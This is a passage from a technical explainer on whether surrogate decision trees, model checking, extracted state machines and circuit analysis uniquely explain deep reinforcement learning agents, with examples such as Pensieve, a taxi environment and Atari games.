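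Such losses seem to be rare. On every dataset where Heile and colleagues could compare PRAXIS with an exact list, it recovered an average of at least 98% of the trees. It also calculates the objective of each tree it returns, so it can check that each one belongs on the list. An engineer can therefore trust a counterexample from PRAXIS more than a unanimous result. If one returned tree never tests the cart's position, that proves a good tree doesn't need to. But even if every returned tree tests the position, a missing tree might not.

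These were all two-class datasets, not agents. The timed runs also used a leaf penalty of 0.02, 40 times the penalty that Jia and colleagues chose for Pensieve. A smaller penalty usually admits many more trees, and the running time of PRAXIS grows with the number of trees it lists, so listing surrogates of an agent could take much longer.

### The trees listed for Pensieve

While a video plays, Pensieve chooses the bitrate of each four-second segment from six options, ranging from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. A high bitrate gives a sharper picture but can empty the buffer (the video already downloaded) and stall playback.

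Jia and colleagues wanted a tree that developers could understand well enough to improve. They had tried to edit a tree with 31 leaves and 14 features, made by an earlier method called Pitree. They changed it to choose the highest bitrate more readily and expected it to do better on fast 5G networks, but its playback score there fell from 3.81 to 3.77. Their system, ComTree, lists many trees and then looks for the one that is easiest to understand.

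ComTree collects states much as DAgger does, using a simulated video player. The states have 25 features, most of them continuous. In one sample of 200,000 states, turning every possible threshold into a column would have produced 704,661 columns. ComTree reduces these to between 40 and 60 by fitting a boosted-tree model and removing the least important columns as long as the model's accuracy does not fall. It then runs TreeFARMS with $\lambda = 0.0005$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a maximum depth of 6.

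Jia and colleagues analysed 64 groups of trees from the resulting set, with about 160,000 trees in total:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Fidelity to Pensieve | 0.906 to 0.909 |
| Number of leaves | 19 to 21 in over 95% of trees |
| Rarely used features | nearly 20% of features appear in fewer than 1% of trees |
| Heavily used features | another 20% appear more than once per tree on average |
| Spread in playback score | 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the network data |

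The "features" in this table are probably the 40 to 60 columns rather than the 25 original quantities. If so, a column such as "buffer at most 12 seconds" might be rare only because most trees use a slightly different threshold for the buffer.

We can estimate how much the tolerance allows. A tree with a fidelity of 0.908 and 20 leaves has an objective of

$$0.092 + 20 \times 0.0005 = 0.102.$$

If the best objective is close to this, 5% of it is about 0.005, so another tree can have half a percentage point more mismatches or ten more leaves. The 64 groups differ by less than that, so they probably come from the better end of the set, and the full set may be much larger than 160,000.

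Half a percentage point is a small difference in practice, but the engineer could easily detect it. With 200,000 independent states, if exactly one of the two trees is right on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in fidelity would be about 0.07 percentage points. Including the worse tree in the list is therefore a judgement that the difference doesn't matter.

The tolerance also protects against small changes in the recording. Xin and colleagues prove that the best tree after deleting a share $k$ of the data is still on the original list if $k$ is at most half of $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Obj}(T^*)$. For an objective of 0.102, the limit is about 0.26%, or 510 of 200,000 states. The test video has about 49 segments, so the list would include the best tree even if any ten viewings were left out of the recording. The guarantee does not cover an entirely new recording, which changes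 far more states.

### What follows for someone reading a tree of Pensieve

The list is good evidence that many different trees can be surrogates of the same deep agent. It is harder to tell whether the trees would mislead readers in different ways, because Jia and colleagues did not compare the explanations readers would draw from them. Of the two trees they describe, the one with the best objective tests four features, and the one they selected as easiest to understand tests only three: the buffer, the last bitrate and the last measured download speed. So a reader who saw the first tree would think Pensieve's reasoning involves at least one feature that the second tree leaves out.

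The second tree's features are less informative because of how the researchers selected the tree. They asked two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to compare trees in pairs, and removed a tree when both models rated it harder to understand. About 94% of the analysed responses mentioned intuitively reasonable features. One version of the instructions listed the last bitrate, the buffer and the download speed as features that developers like to see. A tree that tests exactly these three features may have won because it matches what developers expect, and that would not be evidence that Pensieve relies on them.

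Even with this preference, the models ended four of the eight tests with several trees that they could not narrow down further. When the researchers repeated the comparison, half of the candidates moved by more than 10 places in the final ranking.

The trees could disagree with each other much more than their narrow range of fidelity suggests. Every tree on the list differs from Pensieve on about 9% of states, so by the bound for pairs of surrogates, two of them could differ from each other on nearly 19%. The true figure is probably lower, because trees of this size are likely to make many of the same mistakes, but the paper doesn't report it. TreeFARMS guarantees that the trees are close to the best tree in the class, but that tree may not match the agent closely.

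Removing columns beforehand is a more serious problem for judging uniqueness, because ComTree removes a column when the others can make up for its loss, which is exactly when an alternative explanation exists. Suppose a vehicle's radar and camera always give the same reading. ComTree might remove the camera's columns as redundant, and every tree on the list would then test the radar. A reader might conclude that the agent needs the radar, although it could be using only the camera. PRAXIS has handled a dataset with 472 columns in 35 seconds, so an engineer could now try removing fewer columns to keep more of the alternatives.

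Trees with nearly equal fidelity can differ in playback score, which rises with the bitrate and falls with stalling and sudden changes in quality. On one set of recordings from Puffer, a public streaming service run for research, the listed trees' fidelities were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, but their scores differed by up to 0.12, about 16% of the best tree's score of 0.76.

Pensieve itself scored −0.13 on the same recordings, and its scores varied about five times as much as the tree's. The agent must have failed badly in some sessions, while the trees did not. The researchers had fitted the trees using a different set of network recordings, and the trees evidently did not reproduce whatever goes wrong in Pensieve on Puffer's networks. A safety reviewer would probably learn little about when Pensieve fails, even from the whole list, because all the trees miss these failures.

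### Duplicates in the list

TreeFARMS counts two trees as different if their tests differ, even if they are predictively equivalent. McTavish and colleagues measured how much this inflates the count. They listed trees with a depth of at most 3 for ordinary classification data, using a leaf penalty of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.02, which allows two extra leaves. They first removed trees with a final test that leads to the same answer either way, then used their simplified formulas to count the different rules. The figures are averages over five portions of each dataset.

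| Dataset | Trees on the list | Without useless final tests | Different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS rearrest data | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon survey | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

On average, 5 to 12 trees on the list express each rule. At the same rate, the 160,000 trees for Pensieve would express between 13,000 and 33,000 rules. This estimate is rough, because trees of depth 6 can be rearranged in more ways than trees of depth 3, and Jia and colleagues do not report how many of their trees are equivalent. But it suggests that duplicates alone are unlikely to explain the length of the Pensieve list.

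Duplicates also distort any statistic that counts each tree equally. Suppose a list contains the rules "brake if there is an obstacle, the robot is moving and nobody is steering" and "brake if the radar reading is below 5". The first rule produces six trees, because its three conditions can be tested in any order, while the second produces only one. Six of the seven trees therefore test whether the robot is moving, although only one of the two rules does.

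McTavish and colleagues tested the effect of removing duplicates, using artificial data in which they knew the true importance of three features. They used the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which combines importance scores from all the trees on the list. Removing duplicates brought the results more than a fifth closer to the truth for each feature. On the COMPAS data, removing them made age and juvenile crimes look less important and the number of prior offences look more important.

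The leaf test by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev compares two trees at a time, and 160,000 trees make nearly 13 billion pairs. An engineer can avoid most of these comparisons by first grouping the trees that take the same actions in every recorded state. Equivalent trees fall into the same group, so only trees within a group need the leaf test. If two trees in a group fail the test, their actions differ only in unrecorded states.

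### Checks that a full list allows

After duplicates are removed, the simplest check is to count how many rules use each feature. An engineer can also do this for refits, but those counts depend on which trees the fitting program tends to find. If 2% of the rules on a full list use a feature, at least one good tree uses it, even if a fitting program is unlikely to produce that tree. Neither count is the probability that the agent uses the feature.

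A count gives a test near the root the same weight as one that affects hardly any states. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed calculating a feature's importance in every good model and reporting the lowest and highest values. They call this range *model class reliance*.

Consider again the agent that brakes when its radar and camera readings add up to less than 10, and the two surrogates with one test each, radar below 5 and camera below 5. Suppose the agent and both trees brake in 30% of states. For the radar's permutation importance, we shuffle its readings and see how far fidelity falls. The radar tree now brakes in a random 30% of states, so it matches the agent with probability

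$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.58.$$

The radar tree's fidelity falls from 0.98 to 0.58, which gives the radar an importance of 0.40. In the camera tree, the radar has an importance of 0 because the tree never tests it. The importance of the radar therefore ranges from 0 to 0.40, as does that of the camera. A reader who saw only the radar tree would have given the camera an importance of 0.

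When the lowest value is well above 0, every good tree depends on the feature. Xin and colleagues found this in a survey about bar coupons, where the features recording how often a person went to bars were the most important in all the good trees. In the COMPAS data, features about prior offences were very important in some good trees. The researchers also found that a random quarter of the trees was usually enough to estimate the ranges.

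*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge et al., 2023) proposed reporting only claims that hold for every good model. If good models rank two features differently, the method leaves those features unranked. In the braking example, both trees support the claims that the vehicle brakes whenever both readings are below 5 metres and that braking depends on at least one distance sensor. They do not both support the claim that braking depends on the radar.

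An engineer can check whether a feature is necessary without listing every tree, by removing all the columns for that feature and searching for the best remaining tree. If the best objective rises from 0.102 to 0.110, an increase of about 7.8%, then every tree within 7% of the best must test the feature. This check takes one search for an optimal tree, and it also shows how large the tolerance would have to be before the claim failed.

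*Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (Bonasera and Pisinger, 2026) uses a similar idea to choose decisions that work under many trees. In one test, a restaurant must decide how much to order, and a regression tree (one that predicts a number) picks out similar past days. The method looks for the order that meets its targets under the largest possible set of near-best trees, without listing them. On average, these orders tolerated 17.6% more excess loss than orders based only on the best tree. A safety reviewer could apply the same idea to a single state, such as the last one before a crash, to find how much excess loss can be tolerated before some tree gives a different action.

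A claim can hold for every tree and still be false of the agent. If the class allows only one test, every tree in the braking example uses a single sensor, so the claim "the vehicle needs only one sensor reading to decide" holds for all of them. But the agent adds the two readings, so the claim is false. A larger class would include trees that test both sensors, and the claim would no longer hold for every tree. The engineer should therefore repeat the check with more leaves and more columns before relying on its result.

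### Learning the tree directly

The simplest way to remove the gap between surrogate and agent is to use the tree as the policy from the start. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, developed a method called OMDT that finds the best tree of a given size for a task. Given a full description of the environment, it maximises

$$\sum_s \sum_a x_{s,a}\, r_{s,a},$$

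where $r_{s,a}$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $x_{s,a}$ measures how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. One set of constraints makes these frequencies consistent with how the environment moves from state to state. Another forces the policy to take the action given by the leaf that each state reaches. A general-purpose optimisation program then chooses the tests, the leaf actions and the frequencies all at once.

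On Frozen Lake, a small task in which a learner crosses slippery ice, OMDT found a tree of depth 2 with a discounted return of 0.37 and proved that no other tree of that depth does better. Trees with seven tests came close to the best possible return in 8 of 13 environments.

Vos and Verwer also explain why imitation can do worse. A complicated agent may not fit into a small tree, and VIPER then uses some of the tree's few tests on states that the tree never reaches. A simpler policy might earn almost as much reward and fit completely, and OMDT can choose it because it doesn't have to imitate the agent.

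This solves the problem of faithfulness, since a tree that makes the decisions is an exact account of how they are made. But many other trees may perform as well or nearly as well. A proof that no tree has a higher return doesn't rule out others with the same return. For example, the two equivalent trees for the warehouse robot have the same depth and would always earn the same return. Bonasera and Pisinger point out that even when the best model is unique, many others may come close to it.

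Having several equally good trees causes fewer problems when the tree is the policy itself than when it is a surrogate. If a vehicle runs on a tree that tests only the radar, a reviewer can be sure that the camera doesn't affect its braking. The reviewer would be wrong only to conclude that the task requires the radar, or that the designers had no equally good alternative. When several trees earn nearly the same return, the designers can choose the one that is safest when a sensor fails.

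Listing these alternatives is harder than listing surrogates. TreeFARMS can treat the two sides of a split separately because the recorded states stay the same whatever the tree does. When the tree is the policy, changing an action on one side changes which states the policy reaches later, including states on the other side. OMDT also needs a complete table of states and transitions, and its running time can grow exponentially with problem size, so it can't yet be used for an agent like Pensieve. On small tasks, though, an engineer can forbid a feature and run the search again. If the best return barely falls, the task doesn't require that feature, even if the first tree tested it at the root.

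## Model checking: policies that behave identically but differ inside

Refitting and listing search for other trees that match a fixed agent. One tree can also match several agents that work differently. Model checking can prove that two neural networks behave identically in an environment.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

Model checking needs a model of the environment that lists, for each state and action, the possible next states and their probabilities. Once a policy fixes the action in each state, only chance determines the next state. The result is the policy's *induced Markov chain*, which consists of the states the policy can reach and the probability of each step between them.

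Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that builds this chain for a neural network:

1. Start in the initial state and look up the network's action there.
2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Do the same for each new state until no more appear.

A program called Storm then calculates the exact probability of an event, such as a taxi running out of fuel.

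Suppose a taxi sets off on a road that takes it to its destination 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, roadworks divert it to a side street, where policy 1 refuels and always arrives, while policy 2 drives on and runs out of fuel half the time. The taxi therefore arrives with probability 1 under policy 1 and $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.995$ under policy 2. In 100 runs of policy 2, there is a 37% chance that the taxi never meets the roadworks, in which case the runs would look just like runs of policy 1. The chain includes the side street however rarely the taxi goes there.

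Sampling can also take many runs to reach the same precision. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance that shares the tool's name, reports that its agent has a 3.55% probability of letting a bridge fail. Estimating that probability to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 130,000 simulated runs.

The proof applies only to the written model, so it can miss anything the model leaves out. A chain also records where actions lead but not the actions. If driving north or west into a corner leaves the taxi in the same place, two policies can have the same chain and still choose different actions. An engineer comparing fidelity should compare the actions too, which the tool has already looked up.

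Size is another limit. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, the 2022 tool could check a collision-avoidance agent on an 11-by-11 grid, where the chain had about 1.8 million states. The tool failed on a 12-by-12 grid, where the chain had about 3 million states. Checking an agent with continuous inputs, such as Pensieve, would require a simplified model with a finite number of states.

### One hundred networks cloned from one policy

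In their 2025 study of matching policies, Gross and colleagues used this method on a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Ten features describe the state: two coordinates each for the taxi, the passenger and the destination, the fuel level, whether the passenger is on board, the number of jobs done, and a "done" feature. The first job is always the same, and later ones are random.

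The researchers used Storm to calculate an optimal policy and recorded its action in every state of the model. They then trained 100 networks to imitate these actions, changing only the random seed. When they compared the induced chains, the networks fell into 10 groups. The 82 networks in the largest group all complete five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 sometimes or always fail.

To look for differences within the group of 82, the researchers used *saliency*, a feature attribution that measures how much a network's output would change if a feature changed slightly. For each network, they summed each feature's scores over all recorded states and ranked the features. They published rankings for 21 networks, and the table shows the two that differ most.

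| Feature | Networks 4 and 54 | Networks 14 and 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel | 2 | 3 |
| Taxi's y-coordinate | 3 | 4 |
| Taxi's x-coordinate | 4 | 2 |
| Passenger on board | 5 | 5 |
| Destination's y-coordinate | 6 | 9 |
| Jobs done | 7 | 7 |
| Passenger's y-coordinate | 8 | 6 |
| Destination's x-coordinate | 9 | 10 |
| Passenger's x-coordinate | 10 | 8 |

The 21 networks have nine different rankings, so identical behaviour doesn't determine the ranking. But the differences are modest. "Done" ranks first in all nine, the fuel and the taxi's coordinates rank second to fourth, and whether the passenger is on board ranks fifth. Even the two rankings in the table have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, far higher than the averages for the driving models that Spieker and colleagues compared.

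The published rankings may understate the variety, because the paper shows only networks that share their ranking with at least one other. If it shows every such network, the remaining 61 each have a unique ranking, and some of those rankings may differ more than the published ones do.

Saliency is also doubtful evidence of what the networks rely on. Judging by its name, the feature "done" probably marks the end of an episode. If so, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make, so it can't explain why the taxi turns north in one state and east in another. Saliency can still rank it first, because the score measures how a small change in the feature would affect the network's output, even if that change never happens.

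The score also depends on units. If an engineer rescales fuel from a range of 0–10 to 0–1 and adjusts the network to compensate, every action stays the same, but fuel's saliency becomes ten times as large. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that two policies might look identical under one measure and different under another.

A ranking from a single network needs similar caution. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained an agent on a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The agent achieved the highest possible survival probability in the model, and Gross found that it relied mostly on earlier doses rather than the patient's changing condition. This may well be true of that network, and if so, it is a useful warning. But another network with the same chain might rely on the patient's condition, so a doctor shouldn't conclude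 that the treatment policy itself depends on earlier doses.

### The same networks with more jobs

A test that doesn't depend on saliency gives stronger evidence. Gross and colleagues took five networks with identical chains and different rankings, increased the number of jobs, and rebuilt the chains. The table gives each network's probability of completing all the jobs.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
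|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

All five networks fail at nine and ten jobs, although the optimal policy for those tasks always succeeds. They probably fail because the sixth job takes them beyond their training data. In the five-job task, the episode ends with the fifth job, so the taxi never has to choose an action when the counter reads 5 or more.

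The study didn't fit any surrogate trees, but suppose an engineer fits one to network A's actions in the five-job task. The same tree fits networks B to E equally well, because they take the same actions in the same states. Even if the tree has a fidelity of 100%, it has only one success probability at seven jobs, so it can't predict the results of all five networks, which have four different probabilities between them (0, 0.176, 0.94 and 1).

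In the five-job task, the counter is between 0 and 4 whenever the taxi has a decision to make. CART places its thresholds between recorded values, so the tree can't separate a counter of 5 or 6 from one of 4. All else being equal, it handles the sixth and seventh jobs exactly like the fifth. Such a tree might complete all seven jobs, in which case a safety reviewer who relied on it would approve network A, which never completes all seven.

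The evidence is exact, but it covers only five networks in one small environment. The networks learned by imitation rather than trial and error, so agents trained in the usual way might diverge more or less. The researchers also didn't test networks that share a ranking, so we don't know whether the differences in ranking are related to the failures.

### Using chains to check a surrogate

If a model of the environment is available, an engineer can use the agent's chain to calculate fidelity exactly. Let $n(s)$ be the average number of times per episode that the agent has to choose an action in state $s$. The fidelity of a tree $T$ on visited states is then

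$$F(T) = \frac{\sum_s n(s)\,\mathbf{1}[T(s)=\pi(s)]}{\sum_s n(s)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise. In the roadworks example, suppose policy 1 is the agent and policy 2 is the surrogate. The agent makes one decision at the start of each episode and an average of 0.01 in the side street, so the fidelity is $1/1.01$, or about 99%. The calculation also identifies the side street as the only disagreement state, which a sample might have missed.

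The engineer can check a collection of near-equal trees in a similar way, using a *permissive policy*, which allows in each state any action that at least one of the trees would select. Storm can then calculate the lowest and highest probability of success under these actions. Every tree's probability of success lies within this range, so if the range is narrow, the choice of tree hardly affects it. A wide range is less informative, because it also covers mixtures of actions that no single tree would produce.

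Gross and colleagues built a permissive policy from their five networks. They found a way to complete all ten jobs with certainty under this policy, although none of the networks could do so alone. The policy's model had 6,209 states, compared with 72,064 for the full environment.

Finally, the engineer can change the model, for instance by adding two jobs, and rebuild the chains for both the agent and the tree. If the agent and tree act differently in states that appear only in the new chains, the engineer knows in which states the tree is unreliable.

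### Finite-state machines extracted from agents

Older work shows the same problem with a different kind of surrogate. Some agents have a memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converted such agents into *finite-state machines*. Each machine has a fixed number of memory states, each with its own action, and every new observation moves the machine to its next memory state.

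The researchers trained small networks to compress the agent's memory and observations into units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. They inserted these networks into the agent, adjusted the modified agent where its performance had dropped, and recorded its moves between memory states. A standard algorithm then merged memory states wherever this did not change the recorded behaviour.

They tested the method on problems with known answers. On an artificial task with hidden modes, they recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 trials. They also tried seven simple grammars and reported success on all except the sixth. But their results also show a miss on the fifth, where one compression setting produced 115 states and another needed only four.

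Koul and colleagues converted one agent for the Atari game Pong into state machines, using four compression settings. Three of the machines had three memory states and one had four, and all scored a perfect 21. In the three-state machine they examined, each observation leads to the same action whatever the memory state, so they concluded that the policy needed no memory.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure on newly trained agents and also examined the machines before merging. They counted *decision points*, the memory states from which different observations lead to different next states. Each pair of numbers in the table gives results for two compression settings applied to the same agent.

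| Game | Score | Decision points before merging | Memory states after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Boxing | 100 | 0 and 0 | 19 and 14 |
| Breakout | 404 | 4 and 5 | 8 and 11 |
| MsPacman | 3,060 | 43 and 34 | 21 and 9 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 102 and 35 | 30 and 11 |

This is direct evidence that surrogates of a reinforcement learning agent can differ depending on a choice made in fitting them, while earning the same score. It doesn't measure fidelity, though, and a difference in size alone doesn't necessarily change what a reader concludes.

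Before merging, the Pong machine with the first setting has 383 memory states and no decision points, which suggests that the agent plays a fixed sequence from memory and ignores the screen. After merging, it has three memory states, all of them decision points, which suggests that the agent reacts to the screen. Both versions have the same score and come from the same recordings.

A smaller machine shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent repeats the actions up, up, down, and always sees the same three frames in the same order. Before merging, there are three memory states:

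- State 1 (up) moves to state 2 after frame *a*.
- State 2 (up) moves to state 3 after frame *b*.
- State 3 (down) moves to state 1 after frame *c*.

Each state has only one way out, so the frames seem not to affect the action. The algorithm can merge states 1 and 2 because they have the same action and no recording shows frame *b* in state 1 or frame *a* in state 2. The merged state stays "up" after frame *a* and switches to "down" after frame *b*, so the frames now seem to control the action. Both machines repeat up, up, down forever. We could tell which machine describes the agent correctly only by showing the agent a frame out of its usual order.

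Danesh and colleagues object to merging for a related reason. In Pong and Bowling, frames that look quite different to a person led to the same merged state. A reader can't give such a state a simple meaning, such as "the ball is approaching", even if the machine reproduces the recorded actions perfectly.

They also tested whether the decision points mattered by removing one branch at a time, sending the machine down the most common branch instead, and keeping the change if the score held up. In all seven Atari games they studied, this removed every decision point without lowering the score. One decision point in a Pong machine only separated odd rounds from even ones, in which the ball starts in a slightly different place. The machine won just as easily without it, although an attribution map had highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looked like sensible strategy.

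This shows that the games don't require the observations, because these versions contain no randomness and a fixed sequence of actions can win. It doesn't show that the agents ignored the observations, since some of the original machines branched on them. In lunar lander, which varies from run to run, 184 and 230 decision points remained after the same procedure.

### Looking inside the network

Since networks with identical behaviour can differ inside, an engineer might skip the surrogate and study the network's internal calculations. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to identify the algorithm a network computes and the parts that carry it out. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) moves towards this by looking for groups of neurons that are active together in states labelled with the help of model checking. However,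 neurons can be active together without being needed for the action.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this approach gives a unique explanation. They trained small networks on logical rules such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

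The researchers took a network with two hidden layers of three neurons and deleted parts of it in every possible combination. In 85 cases, the remaining part, called a *circuit*, still computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations, for a total of 45,543.

They also did the reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms. They looked for neurons where changing the activity had the same effect on the output as changing a step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

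As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on more rules at once reduced the number, but only up to about four rules. Agents have to handle many situations, so they might allow fewer interpretations than a network that only computes XOR, but nobody has shown this.

The circuit counts probably make the problem look worse than it is. A circuit that computes XOR on its own may contribute little in the intact network, so the 85 circuits aren't equally good accounts of what the network does. The matches to two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because the researchers found them by changing activity inside the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network, but a reviewer who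 wants to know which calculation it performs would need stricter tests.

Research on larger models gives mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found differently structured circuits with the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analyst's choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

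A narrower question may still have a definite answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks with memory to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all were 100% accurate. They then replaced the activity of selected units with those units' activity on another sequence, to see whether the output followed that sequence instead. For the output to do so more than 90% of the time, they had to replace two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

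They also calculated how many such trials it takes to establish a claim about a network. Let $D^*$ be the average information per trial that separates the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false, and let $\alpha$ be the accepted risk of error. A procedure that is sure to confirm a true claim needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With a 5% risk and a $D^*$ of 0.01, that is about 300. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. This is the situation of someone who only watches the taxi networks complete five jobs, because networks with identical chains produce the same runs with the same probabilities.

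With access to the network's units, the engineer could instead test a claim such as "some group of at most three units carries the passenger's destination". The engineer can confirm this claim even if several different groups of three satisfy it.

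## Intervention tests: which of two equally faithful trees matches the agent

The five taxi networks behaved identically until Gross and colleagues gave them more jobs. Changing the conditions can also distinguish between two surrogate trees that match one agent equally well, as long as the trees give different actions in some state and the engineer can find out what the agent does there.

### Testing the states where the trees disagree

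More recordings of ordinary running won't settle the choice. Let $D$ be the set of states in which trees $T_1$ and $T_2$ choose different actions. Outside $D$ the trees are right or wrong together, so any difference in fidelity comes from $D$:

$$F(T_1) - F(T_2) = P(s \in D,\ T_1(s) = \pi(s)) - P(s \in D,\ T_2(s) = \pi(s)).$$

If the two fidelities are equal, each tree matches the agent equally often in the visited disagreement states. The engineer therefore has to look at those states one by one instead of averaging over them, or go beyond the visited states:

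1. Use the leaf test to find the regions where the two trees disagree. If there are none, stop, because no state can separate the trees.
2. Sort the states in each region into those that the agent visits, those that it could reach after a fault or from a new starting point, and those that can't occur.
3. Give the agent states from each group and record its actions.
4. For each region and group, calculate the share of states in which each tree matches the agent.
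5. From some of these states, change one feature at a time and see whether the agent's action changes.

If the agent has only two possible actions, exactly one tree matches it in each state where the trees disagree. With more actions, both trees can be wrong, so the engineer should also count how often neither matches.

The tree that matches the agent more often than the other may still describe it incorrectly. A correct tree should match the agent in nearly all the disagreement states. If a tree matches in all of 59 randomly chosen disagreement states, the engineer can be 95% confident that it matches in at least 95% of all the disagreement states.

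The third step is easy when the agent and the trees take the same list of numbers as input. If the agent takes screen images as input and the trees test object positions, the engineer has to produce an image in which the objects have moved. If the agent also works out speeds from several frames, the engineer has to produce earlier frames that are consistent with the new one.

### Both trees fail in the braking example

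In the braking example, the agent brakes when its radar and camera readings total less than 10, tree 1 when the radar reads less than 5, and tree 2 when the camera does. Four queries in disagreement states are enough to show what is wrong with the trees:

| Radar | Camera | Agent | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | brakes | brakes | doesn't brake | tree 1 |
| 3 | 9 | doesn't brake | brakes | doesn't brake | tree 2 |
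| 6 | 3 | brakes | doesn't brake | brakes | tree 2 |
| 9 | 3 | doesn't brake | doesn't brake | brakes | tree 1 |

The top two rows differ only in the camera reading, and the agent's action changes between them, so the agent uses the camera, which tree 1 leaves out. The bottom two rows differ only in the radar reading, and the action changes again, so the agent also uses the radar, which tree 2 leaves out.

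A single overall score would hide this. Suppose the engineer samples both readings evenly between 0 and 20 metres. Where only the radar is below 5, tree 1 matches the agent in one sixth of the states and tree 2 in five sixths. Where only the camera is below 5, the shares are reversed. Each tree therefore scores 50% over both regions combined, but an engineer who sampled only one region would wrongly conclude that one tree matches the agent better overall.

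The queries also suggest a better surrogate. With the radar held at 3, the agent stops braking when the camera reading reaches 7. With the radar at 4, it stops braking when the camera reading reaches 6. The two readings add up to 10 both times, so the engineer can add these states to the training data and allow an oblique test on the sum.

### Changing the features that an Atari surrogate relies on

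Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) tried an intervention test on deep agents for 13 Atari games in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*. They wrote a program that divides each frame into shapes of one colour, such as the ball or a paddle, and records each shape's position and velocity. They then fitted decision trees to predict the agents' actions from these features. On episodes not used for fitting, the trees matched the agents in at least 90% of states in 11 of the games. The exceptions were Demon Attack (68%) and Boxing (58%), which have more complicated graphics.

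They wanted to know whether the surrogates were right for the wrong reasons. For this test they replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees and followed these steps:

1. Take a recorded state and use Shapley values to find the shapes that most influence the ensemble's prediction. Keep the top tenth.
2. Replace those shapes' features with values from other recorded states, in up to 800 different ways.
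3. Choose the altered state that most reduces the ensemble's prediction of the original action.
4. Give this state to the agent and see whether its action changes.

Sieusahai and Guzdial queried the agent only at the last step. If the agent relied on quite different features, the interventions would be unlikely to change its action. On average over the games, its action changed in 72% of cases, ranging from 41% in Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man. They compare this result to a correlation and conclude that the surrogate and the agent are well aligned.

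The result supports the surrogate but doesn't rule out others, because a different surrogate could pass the same test. In the braking example, when both readings are low, raising either one to 20 stops the agent from braking. Tree 1 therefore passes a test on the radar and tree 2 passes a test on the camera, although each leaves out one of the two readings the agent uses.

The test also counts any change of action, even to one the surrogate did not predict. It has no control, such as altering an equal number of shapes that the surrogate treats as unimportant. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the 72% comes from the surrogate identifying the right shapes and how much from agents reacting to almost any odd-looking state.

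The results for individual games give some reason for this worry. In Boxing, the tree matched the agent in only 58% of unseen states, yet the agent changed its action in 86% of cases. In Asterix, the tree matched the agent in 96% of unseen states, and the agent changed its action in 41% of cases. Sieusahai and Guzdial take the high rates of changed actions in the more complex games as a sign that the surrogate found the important features even where it predicted badly. An equally simple explanation is that the Boxing agent changes its action easily.

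### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-studied case of two interchangeable features is Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The first to reach 21 points wins, so the final difference in points runs from −21 to 21. The game program moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. A tree can therefore predict where an agent will move its own paddle by testing the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

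In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) came across this by reading a tree. They trained a small network on the positions of objects and relations between them, such as distances, then used VIPER to fit a tree to the network. In one Pong state, the tree chose its action by comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles, and the ball hardly seemed to matter.

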